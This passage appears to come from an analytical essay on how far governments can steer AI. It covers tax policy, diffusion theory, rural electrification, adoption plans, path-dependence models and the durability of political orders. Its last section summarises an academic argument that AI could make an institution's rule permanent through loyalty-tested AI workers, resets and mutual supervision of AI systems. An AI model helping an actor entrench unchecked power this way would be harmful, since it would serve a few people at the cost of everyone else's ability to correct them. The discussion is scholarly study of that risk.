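Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made more practical proposals in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023). They want the US government to fund research on AI that complements workers, set up a centre of AI expertise, and use that expertise to decide which tools belong in publicly funded schools and health care. They also want to limit surveillance of employees and tax labour and equipment more equally.

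The tax proposal addresses a large difference between the tax rates on labour and on the equipment and software that can replace it. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25% and, after the 2017 tax reform, equipment and software at about 5%. At such rates, a company may replace a worker with software even if the software is no cheaper before tax.

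*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) proposes aiming AI at fields where lower prices would greatly increase demand. Programmers became far more productive between 1970 and 2020, yet their number in the United States grew elevenfold. The number of airline pilots grew eightfold. But people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, and the number of farming jobs fell by three-quarters between 1940 and 2020.

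Their argument depends on how much demand grows. If a tool halves the labour needed for each unit and customers buy three times as much, employment rises by half. If customers buy only 50% more, employment falls by a quarter. Even strong demand does not create jobs unless people still do some of the extra work. If AI can write a whole program unaided, a boom in software may create few jobs for programmers.

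Critics doubt that officials can choose the right direction, because the same tool can create jobs in one industry and destroy them in another, and its effects may change as it improves. Officials can also stay with a bad choice for a long time. Miller finds that political and institutional forces kept the Navy's airship programme going after it had stopped being a rational investment.

One reply to the critics is that governments already steer technology, whether they mean to or not. A tax system that favours software over workers pushes companies towards automation, and officials can remove that bias without predicting which technology will succeed. When officials have to choose between technologies, they can test how each one performs. Cuéllar and colleagues recommend randomised trials in high-stakes fields and continued monitoring after a tool is in use. For example, a health agency could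 try two AI tools in different hospitals and compare patients' results and nurses' workloads before buying either for the whole country.

The reply works well for taxes and for services the government buys, but less well for research subsidies, because almost any developer can describe its product as helping workers. General-purpose AI models make this problem worse, because a law firm can use the same model to help its junior lawyers or to avoid hiring any. The effect on workers then depends more on the employer than on the developer.

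### Which features of AI a government could steer in 2026

Military versions of a technology are the easiest for a government to influence, because it is the main customer. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. It designed them to refuse less often when working with classified material and to understand intelligence documents better. Anthropic would have had little reason to build them without those agencies as customers. But the models were an addition to its ordinary products, and Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's later demands.

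**Safety testing** can change details of a system. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had its own reasons to fix such flaws, and another tester might have found them, so this passes the test for steering only weakly. A government could have more influence by blocking a release until the developer fixed a particular danger. The delay to GPT-5.6 suggests a company would cooperate.

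**Openness of weights** is easier to restrict than to encourage. A government could forbid its own companies to publish their most capable models, but as with encryption, it could do little about existing copies or foreign developers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. It probably wasn't the reason OpenAI released one less than two weeks later, since OpenAI had announced in March that it intended to. A government can also pay for an open model itself. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus with open weights, training data and code. Apertus gave users another choice, but it did not make the leading companies more open.

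Governments have had the least success in steering AI away from **labour-saving design**. No frontier developer is known to have redesigned a model to preserve jobs because a government asked it to. US tax policy has moved further towards favouring equipment over workers. A July 2025 law permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately, while employers still pay payroll taxes on wages. Changing this difference in tax treatment would probably affect which AI products companies buy before it affected how developers train their models.

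## How governments affect the spread and use of a technology

The second half of premise 4 is about deployment, meaning who gets a technology and what they use it for. Governments have a better record on deployment than on design. In the 1930s, US government loans brought electricity to many farms sooner than private companies probably would have, and left farmers owning many of the power lines. Several governments now have ambitious plans to spread AI, but there is little evidence yet that these plans have changed how widely people use it.

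### Ding's theory of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, public bodies and households. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that diffusion matters more to a country's power than invention does. He thinks a country gains more by getting a general-purpose technology into use across its whole economy, even if somebody else invented it, than by dominating the most important new industries of its time. Many scholars had assumed that countries rise by dominating those industries.

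Suppose country A dominates a new industry that makes up 3% of its economy and doubles productivity there. Its total output rises by about 3%. Country B has no such industry, but it buys the technology and raises productivity by 10% in businesses that make up 60% of its economy. Its output rises by 6%.

A general-purpose technology spreads slowly because firms have to reorganise their work around it, as factory owners did with electric motors. That gives other countries time to overtake the one that invented it. Firms also need engineers to adapt the technology to a mill or a bank, so a country needs a large number of ordinary engineers more than it needs a few brilliant scientists. Ding therefore treats broad engineering education as the main way for a government to help a technology spread.

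Ding's first historical case is Britain in the Industrial Revolution. Britain had many mechanics and engineers, some of whom learned from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and they spread machinery through one trade after another. Ding argues that this helped Britain more than its dominance of any single industry.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals and had outstanding scientists, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. The case is evidence that a country can lead in science and still gain less from a technological revolution than a rival.

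Computers spread further through the American economy than through Japan's, especially in services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Ding gives part of the credit to the many American universities that taught computer science. The older theory clearly but wrongly predicts that Japan would have overtaken the United States, because Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s.

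These cases are stronger evidence for Ding's claim about diffusion than for a claim about governments. Private donors and members paid for most of the mechanics' institutes. The American government did more, for instance by giving the states land to fund colleges that taught engineering, but it did not run those colleges. A country's training system can matter a great deal even if its government did not plan it.

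### Objections to the theory

The reviews in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raise several objections to Ding's theory. Daniel Drezner's main one is that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can get some warning by counting how many different fields mention a technology in their patents. Drezner's objection matters less for AI now that so many industries use it.

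Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make the more serious criticism that Ding does not specify which kinds of training work, so he risks crediting whatever trained the engineers in a country that succeeded. Ding concedes that the institutions changed from evening lectures to university degrees, but says they all spread engineering knowledge. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute and gives a government little help in choosing what to fund.

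David Kang thinks other causes explain Japan's failure to overtake the United States better than diffusion does. Kang puts most weight on culture, including politics and institutions, and argues that Japan became complacent and put off economic reforms it needed. Kang also thinks Japan was too small, and puts its population at about a third of America's, though it was about half. In response to the point about size, Ding says that in the early 1990s Japan's income per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. But with half the population and 71% of the output, Japan would have had a higher income per person than the United States, so the two figures must use different prices. The strong yen probably raised the 71% figure considerably. Size therefore remains a plausible part of the explanation, and Ding does not address complacency. If Kang is right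 about either size or complacency, the Japanese case is weaker evidence for Ding's argument.

Drezner also doubts that politicians will invest in something that takes decades to pay off. Ding points to the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, as an example of such an investment. He adds that governments can at least avoid doing harm, for example by not turning away Chinese students who would become AI engineers in the United States.

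In the podcast interview *Who will win the AI race?* (Good Authority, 2025), Ding applied the same argument to AI. But AI may need fewer engineers to spread than earlier technologies did, because AI models can now do much of the programming needed to adapt them. A hospital still has to get its records in order, check that the system works on its own patients and persuade its staff to change how they work. Training nurses and managers to do these tasks may help more than training extra programmers.

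### How electricity reached American farms

In 1930, about 85% of nonfarm homes in the United States had electricity, but only about 10% of farms did. Private power companies thought serving farms would be unprofitable. A mile of line cost about $2,000. In a city it served 50 to 200 customers, or $10 to $40 per customer, while in the country it served only about three, or nearly $700 per customer.

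President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 to lend money for rural power lines. According to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback 2013), farmers applied by forming a cooperative, usually with a $5 membership fee, and drawing up a plan. They also had to find a supplier of cheap wholesale power, because the REA turned down projects that looked unable to repay. It lent approved projects the money for 25 years at about 3% interest, when similar loans cost 6%.

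The REA's engineers also cut the cost of a mile of line to about $850, partly by doubling the distance between poles and using simpler equipment. A typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for 800 customers, or less than $300 per customer.

By 1940 the loans had connected more than 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number with electricity. Borrowers repaid almost all of the money, but Kitchens and Fishback estimate that the low interest rates were worth 18% to 26% of the amount lent. On loans of $227 million, that is a subsidy of $41 million to $59 million, or roughly $40 to $60 per farm.

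Counties that received more loans from the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) had larger crops, and their farmland held its value better during the Depression, but their other industries changed little. Counties that later received loans had not already been doing better in the 1920s, so the REA does not seem to have just picked places that were about to grow.

Rural electrification had larger effects in the long term. Lewis and Severnini (2017), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, compared rural counties that got electricity early with similar counties that got it later. To separate the effect of electricity from other local advantages, they used the distance to new power plants, which companies had built mainly to supply cities. They estimate that the average rural household would have given up 24% of a year's income to get electricity. In 2000, decades after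 nearly every farm had electricity, the early counties still had 15% more people than the later ones, as well as higher incomes and property values.

This study measures the effect of early access to the grid, whoever paid for it, so we can't credit the whole effect to the REA. Some of the extra residents would otherwise have lived elsewhere, so the country as a whole gained less than the early counties did.

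Getting an electricity connection does not always change much. In rural Rwanda, Masselus and colleagues (2024) found that households used about as little electricity in 2022 as they had in 2013. Most used it for lighting and charging phones, and only 23% owned any appliance other than a lamp, phone or radio. American farmers were richer than these households when they got electricity, and the US government lent them money for wiring and appliances. Econ Focus' *Electrifying Rural America* (2020) cites researchers who consider this credit crucial to the success of rural electrification in the US. A government that wants people to use AI may likewise have to pay for more than access to a model.

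### What the power companies would have done

The historian Richard Hirsh's *Powering American Farms* (2022) argues that the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) gets too much credit for bringing electricity to farms. Power companies and universities had spent the 1920s working out how farmers could use electricity, and the REA built on their work. According to Woodslane's description of the book, private companies connected more farms than the REA did until 1950.

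In a review of Hirsh's *Powering American Farms*, Glaser agrees that private companies and universities did more to electrify farms than most historians admit, but says that Hirsh neglects the experience of farmers. Another reviewer, in the *Indiana Magazine of History* (2023), complains that Hirsh often takes the power companies' promoters at their word.

We also can't tell from Hirsh's count what the companies would have done without the REA. Once a cooperative could claim an area, a company that waited might lose it for good. Econ Focus quotes Kitchens as saying that the REA "created competition over territory that hadn't been claimed yet". So private companies probably connected some farms after 1935 because of the REA.

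In 1935 the power companies jointly proposed a plan that would have cost more than the Rural Electrification Administration's (REA's) entire $100 million budget and reached too few farms to satisfy the government. Morris Cooke, the REA's first head, complained in *Electrifying the Countryside* (1935) that the companies treated a farmer as a small household customer and ignored how much power a farm could use. He had a reason to blame the companies, but an experiment in the 1920s at Red Wing, Minnesota, supports him. Farms there used 50% more electricity than the organisers expected, though they got their appliances free.

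Between 1925 and 1930, the share of US farms with electricity rose from 3% to 10%, or about 1.4 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would have reached 98% in the 1990s. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, because lines were getting cheaper and the economy eventually recovered from the Depression. Private companies would probably have reached most farms within a few decades of when the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) did, with the most remote farms last.

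The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) mostly accelerated the spread of electricity, but it also changed who controlled it in rural areas. Only 33 electric cooperatives existed in the United States in 1930. By 2013, cooperatives served over 42 million people and maintained 42% of the country's distribution lines. This change in ownership meets the conditions for steering because private ownership was also workable and would almost certainly have prevailed without the REA's loans.

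According to *Bias Against Rural America Hampered Electrification*, 90% of the money lent for rural electrification went to cooperatives, though officials had not planned this. Cooke had expected the power companies to do 90% of the job, because he thought running a utility was too complicated for country people. But most companies disliked the loan conditions and did not apply.

### Plans to spread AI

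China has the most ambitious plan. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, launched AI Plus to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Local governments are helping. Shanghai, for example, offers companies vouchers for computing power, and Beijing began requiring its schools to teach at least eight hours of AI lessons a year. The lessons are close to what Ding would recommend, but eight hours a year is too little to train an engineer.

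The US government has concentrated on its own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to remove obstacles to using AI and to buy it faster. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1. The low price was also good marketing, since an agency that trained its staff on one product might keep paying for it.

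The European Union's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 puts about €1 billion into AI adoption in fields such as health care and manufacturing. It also turns a network of advice centres for small businesses into centres for AI. The EU already had a goal for 75% of its companies to use AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030.

| Policy | Target | Main instruments | Adoption around the start |
|---|---|---|---|
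| China's AI Plus | Over 70% adoption by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Local subsidies, pilot projects, schooling | 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025 |
| US federal adoption | No number | Simpler purchasing, $1 licences | 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 in 2023 |
| EU's Apply AI | 75% of companies using AI, cloud or big data by 2030 | About €1 billion, advice centres | 20% of companies used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 |

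The figures in the last column come from China's internet information centre, the US Government Accountability Office and Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. None of them measures the effect of the policy beside it, because they describe the situation before that policy could have had much effect. They show that AI was already spreading quickly, so attributing any later rise to government policy would require a comparison group.

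The Chinese target is also hard to check because "adoption" can mean different things. A company could count as an adopter because its staff occasionally use a chatbot, or only after it has reorganised a factory around AI. Officials with a 70% target have an incentive to use the looser definition. Ding's theory is about the deeper kind of change, so a country could meet its target through occasional chatbot use and gain little.

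National conditions may matter more than EU programmes. In 2025, 42% of Danish companies used AI, compared with about 5% of Romanian ones, although both countries follow the same EU rules. Danish companies were already among Europe's heaviest users of other digital technology. Ding would expect this pattern, and €1 billion spread over 27 countries is unlikely to change it quickly.

### AI inside government

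A government can change its own use of AI more directly than anyone else's. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that the US government was falling behind industry and that this could leave it unable to govern AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that regulate most industries were furthest behind.

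Some of the causes are hard to fix, and a $1 licence does not remove them. Government data is often sensitive or still on paper, old computer systems do not work well together, and skilled staff can earn more elsewhere. An official who tries something new also gets little reward if it works and a lot of blame if it fails.

Forethought gives three reasons why the gap matters. An agency may need AI to test advanced models, stop cyberattacks or keep track of millions of AI agents. Without staff who understand the technology, it may have to rely on the companies it is supposed to oversee. And if it waits until a crisis to adopt AI, it may rush and not test it properly.

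This matters for premise 3 because a legal power is of little use to an agency that cannot tell when to use it. Under Trump's order of June 2026, for example, the government decides which models need review partly by testing how well the models can hack computers, so it needs people who can design those tests and understand the results.

Forethought expects the gap between companies' AI systems and the government's to grow. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and government systems are always two years behind companies' systems. If companies' systems are rated 8, the government's are rated 2, and a year later the ratings are 16 and 4. The difference grows from 6 to 12, but the government's rating is still a quarter of the companies'. For tasks such as defending against hackers, the ratio may matter more than the difference. A constant delay would then be a serious problem, but it would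 not get worse every year.

Overseeing AI also doesn't require every agency to use it heavily. A small team of experts can find dangerous flaws in a model, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with ChatGPT Agent. Forethought itself suggests prioritising a few agencies, such as those that set technical standards, enforce export controls and protect computer networks. Focusing on these agencies is much easier than modernising the whole government.

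Adopting AI too quickly is also dangerous. Forethought warns that whoever controls a government's AI systems could use them to gain power, that unreliable systems could fail in important jobs, and that rival countries might rush to adopt AI in response. Military uses are especially risky because automated systems on both sides could escalate a conflict before anyone intervened.

Less dramatic failures have already happened. In June 2025, ProPublica reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, had used AI to choose Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool looked only at the first part of each contract and sometimes valued contracts worth as little as $35,000 at $34 million. A human was supposed to check the results, but this works only if the reviewer has time to read the contract.

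Relying on one supplier is risky too. When Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, their staff had to find replacements for reasons unrelated to the models' performance. Agencies are more likely to be able to keep a second supplier, and enough trained people to do the work without AI, if they adopt it gradually rather than during an emergency.

### How governments slow deployment

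Governments can also stop people from using a technology, or allow only some uses. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. Because of the order, the service came back with an age check and a clearer way for people to keep their data out of training.

Governments steer use more directly when they ban particular applications. Since February 2025 the EU has banned most uses of AI to read the emotions of employees and students. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional. Such bans work best against specialised products. A company that sells a therapy app can withdraw it from Illinois, but people there can still discuss their problems with a general chatbot, and the state cannot easily tell when a conversation becomes therapy.

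Local governments also have power over how land is used. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on whether to restrict the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry lost almost all of them. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

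A town can usually refuse to rezone land for a data centre, limit its size and noise, or deny it a local tax break. It cannot stop its residents from using AI, because a data centre hundreds of miles away can serve them just as well. It generally cannot control what the next county builds or what the federal government does on federal land, and a state legislature can often override it. Companies that already have permits may also have a legal right to finish building.

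Although 41 local measures limiting data centres are few in a country with more than 38,000 counties, towns and cities, most of those places lack the spare electricity and land for a large data centre. Losing a good site can therefore delay a company by months. If these limits stay local, they will mostly change where companies build and how much they pay. They would slow AI more if states with many suitable sites adopted similar limits, or if opponents also blocked the power lines and power stations that data centres need.

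## When a government's choice lasts

Most of what a government does to a technology fades, or a later government reverses it, so premise 5, that the change lasts, is often false. Some technical standards last for more than a century, but they usually make little difference to how people live. Political orders make much more difference, and a few have lasted longer. Advanced AI could make political orders more durable, because rulers could preserve their goals exactly and would need fewer people to carry them out. There is much less evidence that anyone will use AI this way than that AI would make it possible.

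### How a small lead becomes permanent

Economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) explains path dependence with a simple model. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology improves as more people adopt it. Nobody owns either technology, and nobody can wait to see which one wins.

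Suppose each adopter values their favourite of two technologies, A and B, at $500 more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds $100 to a technology's value. At first people choose their favourite, and the lead goes up and down at random. But once A is six adopters ahead, its popularity is worth an extra $600, which outweighs a $500 preference for B. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing and the market is locked in.

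If nobody interferes, A and B are equally likely to win. If the government buys five units of A at the start, A then needs a net gain of only one adopter to win, while B needs a net gain of eleven. A's chance of winning rises to 11/12, or about 92%. If the government instead waits until B has won and another hundred people have adopted it, B is 106 ahead, and the government would have to buy 101 units of A just to reopen the contest.

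Arthur therefore advised a government that clearly favoured one technology to "tilt" the process towards it at the start. Later, a small subsidy has no effect, and a large one may drive out the leading technology.

Governments can escape this kind of lock-in more easily than individuals can, and a state strong enough to impose a choice can often reverse it. A driver cannot safely switch sides of the road alone, but the Swedish government moved all traffic from the left to the right on 3 September 1967, even though voters had rejected the idea by about five to one in 1955.

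### An urn with two designs

An even simpler model shows how much timing matters. An urn holds a white ball for each adopter of design A and a black ball for each adopter of design B. Each new adopter draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, and so copies a randomly chosen earlier adopter.

With one adopter of each design, A's expected final share is 1/2. Now suppose the government buys five units of A, so that A has six of the seven adopters. The next adopter will copy A with probability 6/7, so on average newcomers join in the existing proportions and the expected share stays the same:

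expected final share of A = (1 + 5) ÷ (2 + 5) = 6/7, or about 86%

If there are already fifty adopters of each design, the same five purchases have much less effect:

expected final share of A = (50 + 5) ÷ (100 + 5) = 55/105, or about 52%

To raise the expected share to 6/7 at that stage, the government would have to buy 250 units.

The example assumes that newcomers copy perfectly and never compare the designs, that they are as likely to copy a government agency as anyone else, and that nobody switches later. *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* (Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1991) showed that the outcome depends heavily on perfect copying. If each newcomer has a 10% chance of choosing the opposite design from the person they consult, the market always ends up evenly split, and the government's purchases make no permanent difference.

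The result changes again if each newcomer consults three earlier adopters and follows the majority 90% of the time. The market then settles at about 85% for one design and 15% for the other. Early purchases make the government's favourite more likely to get the 85%, but a small push lasts only if people tend to follow the majority.

Now suppose B is better, and one in ten people who would have copied an A user notices and chooses B instead. If A's share is x, the next adopter chooses A with probability 0.9x. That is less than x, so A's share eventually falls to zero no matter how many units the government bought.

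But A's share can take a long time to fall. If A starts with six of seven adopters, it still has about 43% of the market when there are more than 7,000 adopters. If nine in ten people noticed that B was better, A's share would halve each time the number of adopters roughly doubled. An inferior AI model backed by a government is probably closer to this second case, because customers can test models side by side and often switch easily.

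### Whether markets really get stuck

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets get stuck with bad technologies as often as Arthur's followers believe. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) discusses an example of Arthur's in which technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B only 4. After 100 adoptions, A would be worth 20 and B 34. Everyone chooses A because it is better at the time, so B never gets enough users to become the more valuable technology.

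Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a company that owned B could sell it cheaply to the first customers and make the money back later. Customers who expected B to catch on might also choose it from the start. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) argues that expectations can make lock-in worse. Both are possible, because people have a reason to buy the technology they expect to win, whether or not it is better.

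The best-known evidence for lock-in is also weak. Little evidence supports the popular story that typists are stuck with QWERTY even though a much faster keyboard exists. August Dvorak, who designed the rival keyboard in the 1930s, himself supervised the Navy study that favoured it, and Liebowitz and Margolis found that other studies showed little or no advantage. In home video, Sony's Betamax lost to VHS despite a two-year head start. Its first tapes held only an hour, too short for a film.

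These criticisms weaken premise 5 less than they weaken the claim that markets often choose badly. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that past choices commonly persist, but they dispute that people stay with a bad choice when a better one was feasible. If two designs are equally good for the buyer, nobody can make much money by undoing the government's choice between them. The light-water reactor may be an example.

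A design can also serve its buyers as well as the alternatives do but be much worse for everyone else. Companies have little reason to replace an AI system that serves them well but puts other people at risk. Governments are therefore most likely to have a lasting effect when they choose between designs that buyers like about equally but that affect other people differently.

A government's choice can also last because the option it chose would have won anyway. In 1846 Parliament made 4 feet 8½ inches the standard gauge for new passenger railways in Great Britain, and more than half of the world's railways now use it. But when Parliament acted, that gauge already had about seven times as many miles of British track as its wider rival. Parliament probably helped it win faster and more completely, but we can't attribute the gauge's 180 years of use to that decision.

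### Why most effects fade

An effect that shrinks by 5% a year halves in under 14 years. After a century, about 0.6% of it (0.95¹⁰⁰) is left. The sum of the effects over all years, without end, is only 20 times the effect in the first year.

Nobody has measured how quickly government influence on technology generally fades, so the 5% is only an illustration. For comparison, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimated that half of national constitutions fail within 19 years. If they kept failing at that rate, about one in forty would survive for a century. Constitutions are meant to be hard to change, so we might expect ordinary technology policy to be replaced sooner.

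Some policies end abruptly. The executive order that made AI developers share safety test results lasted less than 15 months. The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land began in 1973, and Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal it in June 2025. The ban may still have had a lasting effect, since it discouraged companies from developing supersonic airliners for half a century. That effect will shrink if companies now make up the lost progress.

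Other effects outlive the policies that caused them. Decades later, wartime research contracts and early electrification still affected where Americans lived and worked, but this doesn't show that a government can fix a technology's direction for that long.

How quickly the average government choice fades matters less over very long periods. Suppose 99 out of 100 choices fade by 5% a year and one never fades. After a thousand years, that one choice accounts for practically all of the remaining effect. So Premise 5 could be false of nearly every government choice and still be true of the choices that matter most for the long-run trajectory. But nobody knows whether the share that never fades is one in a hundred, one in a million or zero.

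### Acting before anyone knows enough

The urn example suggests that governments should act early, but that is when they know least about a technology's consequences. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) explains that governments need to anticipate a technology's effects before changing its course becomes slow and expensive, and that this is especially hard for the technologies that transform society most.

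The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules for these models after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, by which time the leading developers had products, customers and lobbyists.

It can still be worth acting on a poor guess. In the urn example, five purchases move the expected final share by 36 percentage points when there is one adopter of each design, but by only 2.4 points when there are fifty. Suppose early officials pick the better design 55% of the time and late officials pick it 90% of the time. We can subtract the harm when they are wrong from the benefit when they are right:

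early: (0.55 − 0.45) × 36 = 3.6 points towards the better design

late: (0.90 − 0.10) × 2.4 = 1.9 points towards the better design

Acting early is better here, even though the officials are only slightly more likely than chance to be right. If they were right only 52% of the time, the early figure would fall to 1.4 points and waiting would be better. The calculation assumes that a wrong choice does no more harm than a right choice does good. If a mistake could be catastrophic, officials would need to be much more confident before acting, unless waiting was just as dangerous.

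Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A government could, for example, give a new AI rule an expiry date. This protects people from the government's mistakes, but it also makes the rule less likely to last. A cautious government may therefore choose to have less long-run influence than it could.

### Whether competition overrides choice

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops mostly by its own logic and that societies adapt to it. The simplest version is false, since people decide what to build. The political scientist Allan Dafoe defends a more careful version, in which military and economic competition limit which choices can survive. A state may refuse a useful technology, but if its rivals adopt it, the state becomes relatively poorer or weaker and must then copy them or risk defeat.

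Japan is a common example. It almost gave up guns during its long isolation, and that choice lasted for over two centuries, until a stronger state could threaten the country. Japan began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Milner and Solstad argue more generally, in *Technological Change and the International System*, that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of technology when competition between states is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion.

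Competition may explain less of history than this suggests. *Myths of military revolution* argues that the features that defined Europe's military revolution were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. If so, a favourite example of military competition determining the winners is much weaker, namely the popular theory that wars within Europe produced the guns, tactics and states that let Europeans conquer other continents.

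Biological weapons are a useful test because powerful states agreed to give them up while still rivals. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. An international ban came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but the United States did not restart its own programme.

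Nixon's choice has therefore lasted for more than half a century, even though the main rival cheated. This counts against the idea that competition overrides every choice. But the United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, because they are slow and unpredictable and can infect the side that uses them, and it already had nuclear weapons. The case fits Dafoe's theory, which predicts that restraint will fail when it puts a state at a serious disadvantage.

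AI is much more useful than biological weapons, both to armies and to businesses, so a country would lose more by giving it up. One government is therefore unlikely to be able to stop advanced AI for long while its rivals continue. Governments have more freedom in choices that don't weaken their country. Competition may have pushed every rich country to adopt electricity, but it did not determine whether companies or cooperatives would own the power lines on American farms. Dafoe similarly argues that people's choices are easier to see when we look closely, while the pressure of competition is easier to see over long periods and large areas.

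Many people who work on AI policy reject talk of inevitability. Bengio and 74 other experts wrote in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" and that societies and governments will decide it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* blames the apparent inevitability of AI's current course partly on companies' promises of artificial general intelligence. This suspicion is justified, since a company that wants less regulation benefits if officials think they have no choice. But that belief can be true even if it benefits companies, and a government that ignores competition may find that its choices do not last.

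### Technical standards and political orders

A technical standard lasts because changing it is inconvenient once people have bought the equipment and learned to use it. Nobody needs to force them to continue. The standard ends when something much better comes along or the whole technology becomes obsolete. A railway gauge can last two centuries and still have little influence on who governs a country or how its people are treated.

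A political order lasts partly because the people who benefit from it defend it. They can jail opponents, control schools and stop rivals from organising. Liebowitz and Margolis, who are sceptical of market lock-in, accept that bad arrangements might last a long time outside markets. Someone with a better keyboard can sell it, but people living under a despot cannot make an enforceable contract to pay the despot to leave.

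The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that institutions and ideas are often easy to change early on and then become rigid. He compares them to glass, which can take many shapes while molten. For example, Americans ratified eleven amendments to their Constitution within six years of its taking effect. In the past fifty years they have ratified only one, which Congress had proposed in 1789.

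MacAskill's most striking example of a lasting choice is the Han dynasty's decision in the second century BC to give Confucianism official support. Until then, several schools of thought had competed in China. Confucianism had periods of decline, but candidates for government jobs were still taking examinations on its texts in the early twentieth century. No technical standard chosen by a government has influenced so many people for so long.

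These examples are unusual, and people remember them because they lasted. The typical constitution fails within a generation. Even in the American case, the text has lasted better than the way of governing it set out, because courts and later politicians have greatly changed what it means in practice. Political orders can matter more than standards, but their record gives little reason to expect any particular one to be permanent.

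### How AI could make a political order last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change that record. They assume AI systems that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think an institution could use such systems to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

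Their argument starts with memory. A ruler's written instructions can't cover every future situation, and successors may interpret them differently. An AI system could store a much more detailed understanding of what the founders wanted and answer questions about new cases. Digital copies also make errors easy to correct. Suppose each of three copies of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage between checks. The chance of damage to at least two, which could mislead a majority vote, is:

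3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

With five copies, the chance that most are damaged falls to about 0.001%. That figure holds only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

The institution also needs workers who share its goals. Human officials have their own ambitions, but an institution could use AI systems it had designed and tested for loyalty. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version, because the systems need not be smarter than humans and a dominant institution could ban less loyal competitors.

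Those systems might still change their goals as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them to a tested version, give the same task to several systems, and have others supervise the work. If a new idea repeatedly made its systems disloyal, the institution could stop them from studying it. In an extreme case, the institution could halt progress in philosophy or technology.

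Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. If it already had undisputed military and economic power, it could watch for anyone building a rival force and keep backups all over the world. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution could survive most disasters that would destroy a human government.

Finnveden and colleagues also explain why past governments were less stable. Foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technologies changed people's values, and soldiers or citizens rebelled. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. An AI-run world government would have no foreign enemies on Earth, its AI leaders would not age, and its soldiers would not rebel. But ageing may be the least important of these causes. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which they cite, suggests that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only four years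 longer.

### How strong the argument is

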